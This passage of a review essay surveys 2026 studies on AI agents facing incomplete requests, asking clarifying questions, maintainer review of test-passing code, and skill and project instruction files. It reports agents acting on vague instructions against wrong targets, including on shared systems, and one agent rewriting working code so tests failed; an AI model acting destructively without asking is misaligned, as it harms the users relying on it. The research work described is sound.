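Between 27.0% and 46.3% of runs had at least one of the two faults, depending on the set-up. The range in the paper's abstract is 55.8% to 67.8%, but that excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

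DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and the most mistakes, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. Someone choosing an agent to look after a live database might prefer Haiku, which completed fewer tasks but asked far more often.

Agents made the most mistakes when the instruction didn't clearly identify the object to act on. When the instruction named the object exactly and the agent acted, 67.9% of runs were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest description of the object, 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Describing the action vaguely did less harm, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were hardly more cautious about shared systems, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

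Agents did ask more often as the description of the object got vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that the question is obvious in these cases, because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A shared system makes a mistake more serious, but it doesn't give the agent a specific question to ask.

These were small, cheap models, and they worked without anyone approving their actions. Requiring approval might not help much, though. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission requests.

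### When somebody answers

Neither of these benchmarks gave agents an answer. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a tool for asking questions and used a language model to play the user. They made their incomplete requests in three steps:

1. A model divides a complete request into separate pieces of information and estimates how essential each one is and how easily an agent could guess it.
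2. The model deletes one or two pieces.
3. Agents try the shortened request several times, which shows whether they always fail without the missing information, sometimes succeed, or reliably work it out.

This produced 285 shortened requests from three existing benchmarks. The simulated user had the original request but answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table shows some of the results for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. A model succeeded if at least one of its three attempts did.

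| Benchmark and model | Complete request | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
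| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(The 91% is not really an improvement on 88%, because the first column for SWE-Bench Pro covers 75 original tasks and the others cover 100 shortened versions.)

The size of the initial drop depends largely on which requests Pu and colleagues chose. For MCP-Atlas, they started with tasks that their reference models could do, then selected the shortened versions so that agents had always failed on half of them. How much the models recovered by asking is more informative. On MCP-Atlas, all three models in the table recovered more than half of what they had lost. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often and recovered fully, while the two models that seldom or never asked recovered nothing.

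Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive. With the helpful user, it asked more than twice as many questions (266 versus 124), and its score for partial progress rose by about nine points more (25.6 versus 16.7).

A vague phrase may be harder for an agent to handle than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a deleted detail could alert them that something was missing. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

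### Training a model to ask better questions

Agents that frequently ask questions may still ask them poorly. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault was combining several questions into one. They also judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to train a model to ask fewer, better questions about software problems. They first removed different kinds of detail from problem reports to see which mattered most. An agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as a crash message, seemed to matter most, perhaps because it often points to the faulty file, but the differences between kinds of information were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

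They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. However, the paper is inconsistent on this point: error information was missing from 33% of the incomplete reports they studied according to the text, but from 65% according to the table. If the table is right, error information was both the most important kind of detail and the one people most often left out.

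They then looked at which questions a user could answer. Someone who reports a fault can probably say what web address appeared in the error message, but is unlikely to know the internal state of the cache manager. The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, with rewards for questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not already covered by the report. An agent solved 36.8% of the problems with CLARITI's questions, the same as with questions from the much larger GPT-5. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

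### Deleted facts and unstated know-how

All four studies start from a complete text and remove something from it, so the missing item is a fact that somebody has already put into words. In the two studies with a simulated user, that user has the original text. Such a fact is, in Collins's terms, the easiest kind of relational tacit knowledge to recover, because one good question is enough. The results show whether agents notice a gap and ask about it, but not what would happen if the user, like the physicians who struggled to justify MYCIN's rules, could not answer.

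CLARITI's training has the same limit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable only if the answer was in the original report. If the model asked a maintainer why two similar functions had to stay separate, and nobody had written down the reason, the question would count as unanswerable, even though it may be the one an experienced programmer would ask. Training on this measure could teach a model to avoid asking about the know-how that is missing from the documents.

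Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, makes a similar distinction for software in general. Implicit context is what one could in principle infer from other information, such as old notes and conversations. Tacit context is undocumented, and often people have never consciously put it into words. She describes a chemical company that moved its monitoring into a central control room and then had less control over the plant than it expected. Experienced operators had been noticing smells and changes in sound as they walked around, and these did not reach the control room.

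In software, much of the tacit context is why the designers built a system the way they did. Shaw mentions several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture that used AI to work out a system's design from its code. They largely succeeded in finding the parts and the connections between them, but mostly failed to recover the ideas that led to that structure.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

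An agent can write code that passes every test but that the project's maintainers would not want. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied how often this happens. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports, and 265 of the changes had passed its tests.

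The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the agents relative to that figure, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

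The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests had missed an error. A project could write down many of its conventions, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The remaining rejections, whose number is unknown, depended on judgement the maintainers could not have written down beforehand.

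On average, the maintainers considered the human changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, yet they would have sent back almost a third of them. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the problems were old and standards had changed, or because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. But if maintainers disagree about the last 10%, no instruction to an agent can specify exactly what they will accept.

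The agents also had only one attempt. A human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Comments on a specific mistake drew out much of what R1's experts had failed to mention. METR says its result does not show a basic limit on what agents can do.

METR (2025) had already done a smaller study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks that typically required much larger changes. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then checked for things like missing documentation, inadequate tests and hard-to-read code, and concluded that scoring by tests alone overestimated the agent.

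Tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI points out that contributors and maintainers often settle the details of a change in long discussions, so the original problem report, the final code and the tests may not match. An agent that sees only the report can write a good solution and still fail a test for a detail that people agreed on later. In its 2026 study, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. But SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks with unfair tests, so wrong rejections may be more common elsewhere.

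### What experts notice in a design

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change before anyone writes the code. A contributor submits a proposal, and experienced members criticise it in public until they agree on a final version. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses 58 of these proposals from seven projects, including Linux and Python. An agent gets the first version of a proposal, the code as it was at the time, and the project's earlier proposals. It must list the proposal's problems and suggest changes. Three language models grade its list against criteria taken from those members' comments.

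One proposal was for Kubernetes, which assigns programs to the computers in a cluster. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors and the cluster has only four. If each job gets two, neither can start. The proposal let a job hold the processors it had while it waited for the rest, up to a time limit set by the job's owner. Reviewers noticed that two jobs could still block each other. They also objected to letting users choose how long they hold scarce processors, because in Kubernetes administrators decide how people share a cluster.

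A careful reader could work out the first problem from the proposal. Seeing the second as a problem requires knowing how the project's developers prefer to do things, which people learn mainly by working on the project. That knowledge is closer to tacit know-how than a deleted file name is.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. Of the problems the experts raised, 58% were things the proposal had left out, and the 23 agents found only 22.8% of these on average. The agents did worst on the scope of a proposal and the reasons behind it, meeting 11.1% of the criteria. Opus 5.5 met 65.0% of the criteria on questions such as whether a change would still work with older software.

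These scores compare an agent with a group of reviewers, not with one expert. The discussions averaged 15 reviewers and 94 comments, and a score of 1 means matching all of them together. A single Kubernetes maintainer might also score well below 1, much as each student in the Nottingham experiment on rocks covered only part of the subject. An agent also gets no credit for a good point that the reviewers missed, and it loses points for contradicting their decision, even if both options were reasonable.

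Once the reviewers had a specific proposal to review, they stated everything the benchmark measures. Some of this information may have been available to the agents in earlier discussions. Agents used 36% to 65% of their actions to inspect code and only 6% to 16% to consult earlier proposals and discussions. *SLR-Eval* suggests that reading more of the history might help, but does not test this.

### What newer models have improved

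Models have become very good at writing code to a given specification. According to *SLR-Eval*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% when the benchmark was new to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. Code quality has also improved. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the earlier Claude Opus 4 mainly in drawing fewer complaints about quality from maintainers. The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, so the rejection rate it reported is probably too high for current models.

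Progress on incomplete requests is less clear. Of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, both released in 2026, were the top two on complete requests. On the altered requests they came fourth and fifth, with average success rates of 17.0% and 13.6%. The smaller of the two DeepSeek models came first, with 24.8%.

Newer models are not always better at reviewing designs. At the medium effort setting, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.14 on *SLR-Eval*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.21. More effort can help a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24 at medium effort and 0.447 at the maximum. The agents could therefore have found some of what they missed with more work on the problem and no extra information.

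None of these scores measures how much of the know-how agents still lack could be written down. When engineers step in to correct an agent, some may supply a fact they forgot to put in the request, and others may enforce a convention the team could add to a written guide. Others may see that working code is wrong for the project without being able to say why. A company could find out by having its engineers record their reason each time they step in, or note that they can't give one.

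## Skill files: writing down know-how for agents

If engineers record why they had to correct an agent, someone can put those reasons in a skill file, a written guide that the agent receives as part of its input on later tasks. Some skill files cover one kind of task, such as measuring cells in microscope images, and others cover one software project. Both kinds are now common. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million task guides, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 60,000 open-source projects with their own guide.

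### What the files contain

People usually call an agent's guide to a task a "skill". It is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference material. The instructions begin with a name and a short description. As *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains, the harness gives the model only the names and descriptions of the available skills at the start of a session. The model uses these to decide whether a skill applies to its task, and loads the full instructions only if it does.

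Here is an invented skill for an office agent:

```
name: sending-invoices
description: Use when sending an invoice to a customer.

Rule: Do not send invoices on the last working day of the month.
Reason: The accounts team closes the month's books that day and
has to enter anything later by hand.
Exception: If the customer's contract requires that date, send the
invoice and tell the accounts team.
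```

The agent gets the first two lines in every session and the rest only if it opens the skill. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the reason makes the rule easier to extend. An agent that knows the reason could work out that it should hold back credit notes too.

For a software project, developers usually name the file AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads the whole file at the start of every session. Developers write these files themselves or have an agent draft them with a built-in command. The files typically describe how the code is organised, how to build and test it, and which conventions to follow. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks, the developer-written files averaged 641 words.

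### Do skills help?

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a specialist between one and four hours. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness ran every task three times with relevant skills and three times without. The skills could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answer to the task. With skills, average success rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

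The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models already know more about those two fields. The most useful skills supplied details an agent could not have guessed, such as well-tested settings for a script, oddities in a data source or the exact format of an output file.

Standard-length skills raised success by 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. On 13 tasks, the skills made results worse. The common cause was that they prescribed a single elaborate method without stating when a simpler one would do.

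The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most users would get, because reviewers had rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Dong and colleagues also point out that a person had already picked the right skills for each task, whereas in practice an agent has to find them in a library of mostly irrelevant ones. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a test on web development, skills lowered the average success of all four models by 1.3 to 4.2 points and made the models process at least 72% more text.

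### Skills that models write

Li and colleagues also had three of the set-ups write their own skills before attempting the tasks. The middle column below is calculated from the published differences.

| Set-up | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

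All three did worse with their own skills than with none, partly because agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, and because writing them took effort away from the task. Some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence. *FinSkillBench* (2026), on investment management, found that skills written by the models made almost no difference, while curated ones gave a large improvement.

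A model that writes a guide from general knowledge can mostly write down only what it would have known anyway. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) supports this explanation. Two models rewrote the skills from *SkillsBench* over 30 rounds with no feedback on the results, and agents scored 6.0 points lower on average with the rewritten skills than with the originals. The rewriting mostly removed material that models do not write on their own.

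Models write better skill files when they have evidence to work from. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), models compiled skills from records of runs that had passed a check. On AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, these skills raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate at its lowest effort setting from 50.3% to 72.8%. Drawing on real conversations similarly improved the model's guide for mathematics tutors.

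### Do project files help?

The results for project files are less encouraging. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four models on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects that had a developer-written file. Each model tried each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by an agent. On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the agents' files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. The agents' files raised the cost of a task by 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

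The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost.

Khatri (2026) found similar results on 17 tasks in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without the project file and 55.6% with it, while Codex's success rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri looked at attempts that had nearly passed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one, the agent built all of a complicated feature but introduced a bug. The study was small, though, and by Khatri's calculation it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time.

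Both studies counted a task as solved if the code passed the tests. A line in the project file about naming conventions could be valuable to maintainers without affecting this score. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite every task description to make it detailed and precise, which may have filled the gaps that a project file is meant to fill. A more informative study would have maintainers review changes that agents made with and without the file, and compare how many they accept.

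In Khatri's study, one line in a project's file does seem to have helped. It warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the whole file in its input, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex did not get faster. Still, an experienced colleague would mention a warning like this, and nobody would learn it from the code itself. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly found that adding a rule to a skill changed agents' behaviour mainly when the rule named a command or file location that the old version had not mentioned.

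### Files that go out of date

A project file describes the project as it was when the file was written. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a count of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after being added.

To find out what agents do with an outdated file, they built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, then had agents add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

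Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness passes on the file as an instruction and the code as information. Developers train models to rank instructions higher so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file to give existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%.

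That sentence suited these projects because it was always the file that was out of date. If a team had just adopted a new convention but not yet converted its old code, the same sentence would make agents keep using the old convention.

### PRAXIS: learning conventions by practising

Some conventions never reach a file because nobody on the project has stated them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tried to recover these from the code. They begin with a failure. An agent had to write a function that sets up a search system, which finds passages in documents for a language model to use. The agent had the source code of everything the function depended on, along with summaries. The function it wrote ran without errors but passed none of the tests, because it broke two unwritten conventions:

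- The project adds a standard wording to every search query before converting it into numbers. The documents need the same wording, or queries and documents will not match properly. The agent left it out.
- Other parts of the project look up the language model in a shared register. The agent did not add the model to the register, so those parts used a default model without any warning.

From this and other failures, Jiang and colleagues identify three properties of such knowledge. It comes to light when someone tries to write the code, and rarely when they only read it. It is spread across several connected parts of the project. An agent that lacks it does not notice the gap. The agent in the example submitted its work without looking for either convention. Being able to ask questions would probably not have helped, because the agent had no reason to think anything was missing.

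PRAXIS therefore makes the agent practise on the project first:

1. A program picks existing functions that contain the project's own rules or connect to many other functions, and removes the code inside them.
2. The agent rewrites each function. The program runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent can revise its version up to three times.
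3. The agent writes notes on what it learned. Each note contains a convention, when it applies, the evidence for it and a score for how reliable it is.
4. The program attaches each note to the function it came from, and to connected functions if it is relevant there.
5. When an agent later opens one of these functions during real work, the reliable notes appear automatically.

With PRAXIS, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 32.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.1% without it. The best rival system solved 27.5%. The gain depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

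PRAXIS recovered this knowledge without asking any developers, so it must have been in the code, much as the right length for the leads was in the copied lasers, and not only in developers' minds, as Jiang and colleagues describe it. Shaw would probably call it implicit rather than tacit. Although Jiang and colleagues also argue that reading the code cannot recover it, the agent still solved 27.5% of tasks when they replaced the practice with plain reading and kept the rest of the method. Practice therefore accounted for only about a third of the gain. (The percentages fit a total of 131 tasks, in which case practice added six solved tasks.) Much of the benefit apparently came from organising the notes well and showing them at the right moment.

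The method also needs a working function to compare with the agent's version. It can find conventions the code already follows, but not why the team chose them or what the team would reject.

### Guides that grow from corrections

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from people's corrections, as the builders of R1 and Garvan-ES1 did. Suppose a user complains that a coding agent has left temporary files behind again. TellOnce works out which future tasks, if any, the complaint should apply to. It compares the complaint with its existing rules, then revises or replaces one or adds a new one, along with any exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares an automatic check so that the agent can fix a violation before it finishes.

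The checks helped agents meet users' preferences. In a test based on one user's past corrections, agents met 31.6% of the user's preferences with no rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules came with checks. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 55.5% of its turns with the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2% with the full system. So agents often fail to follow even a clearly written rule that they have been given.

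Ripple-down rules rechecked every stored case whenever an expert added a rule. TellOnce compares a new rule with the existing rules and tests the new check on three to nine invented cases, but Zhou and colleagues describe no step that reruns earlier tasks. A new rule could therefore spoil work the agent used to do well, and nobody would know until it happened. The risk is greater than with ripple-down rules because a broadly worded line in an agent's guide can affect almost any later task.

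Rechecking is possible for some kinds of work. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai et al., 2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings and writes new skills after recurring errors. A model finds the errors by comparing the system's answers with reference answers, so no person corrects anything. Before accepting a skill, the system reruns a protected set of 120 questions, and it rejects the skill if any correct answer becomes wrong. It accepted 6 of 33 proposed skills. Five others failed the recheck, which exposed seven new errors. One rejected skill helped with questions that needed several steps, but it also made the system break simple questions into unnecessary parts.

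Without the recheck, that skill would have looked like an improvement. These questions are easy to recheck because they have reference answers. For a coding agent, though, someone would have to rerun whole tasks and decide whether each result was still acceptable.

### Is enough written context enough?

Some practitioners think the main problem is that people don't prepare. In *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, Zigler (2026) argues for writing down one's expertise before any agent starts work. At a five-hour programming contest, Zigler spent about two hours producing ten documents (9,386 words) and dividing the work into 64 small tasks. The documents included Zigler's dictated thoughts, from experience as a teacher, on how students learn. Four agents then built a working educational website whose structure needed no major changes. Zigler acknowledges that this was one project with no control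 group, by someone who knew both teaching and programming.

Controlled tests provide better evidence that written know-how can help agents. On one task in *SkillsBench*, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4% when agents had a suitable skill. PRAXIS also shows that notes can convey at least some conventions that no developer had written down.

Others expect that some of the know-how can't be written down. Prakash (2026), in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, calls tacit knowledge "the hardest requirement in enterprise AI". The best evidence for this view is that agents still often fail at work that depends on judgement. *sudo L7* (2026) tested them on the work of senior engineers, such as making the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. No agent passed much more than half of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%. In *SkillsBench*, agents failed about half of their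 attempts even with skills that people had chosen for the task. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a method for turning master practitioners' expertise into skills, still has the agent pause in unusual cases and sometimes refer the case to someone else.

These failures are only indirect evidence. In *sudo L7*, missing one critical point fails the whole attempt, and a better guide might have supplied that point. The agents may also have had all the information they needed and used it badly, as in the attempts Khatri examined. No test of this kind can show that a piece of know-how is impossible to write down.

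The first side has a harder problem, because it claims that writing down enough of the know-how is sufficient. The most comprehensive skill files barely helped, and agents often broke rules in their input. Good skill files seem to be short and to focus on what the agent doesn't already know, so somebody has to keep finding out what that is.

People also have to keep the files correct. TellOnce learns a preference only after a user notices a mistake and complains. If the accounts team in the invented invoice example started closing its books a day earlier, the agent would keep sending invoices on the new closing day and holding them back on the old one until someone changed the file.
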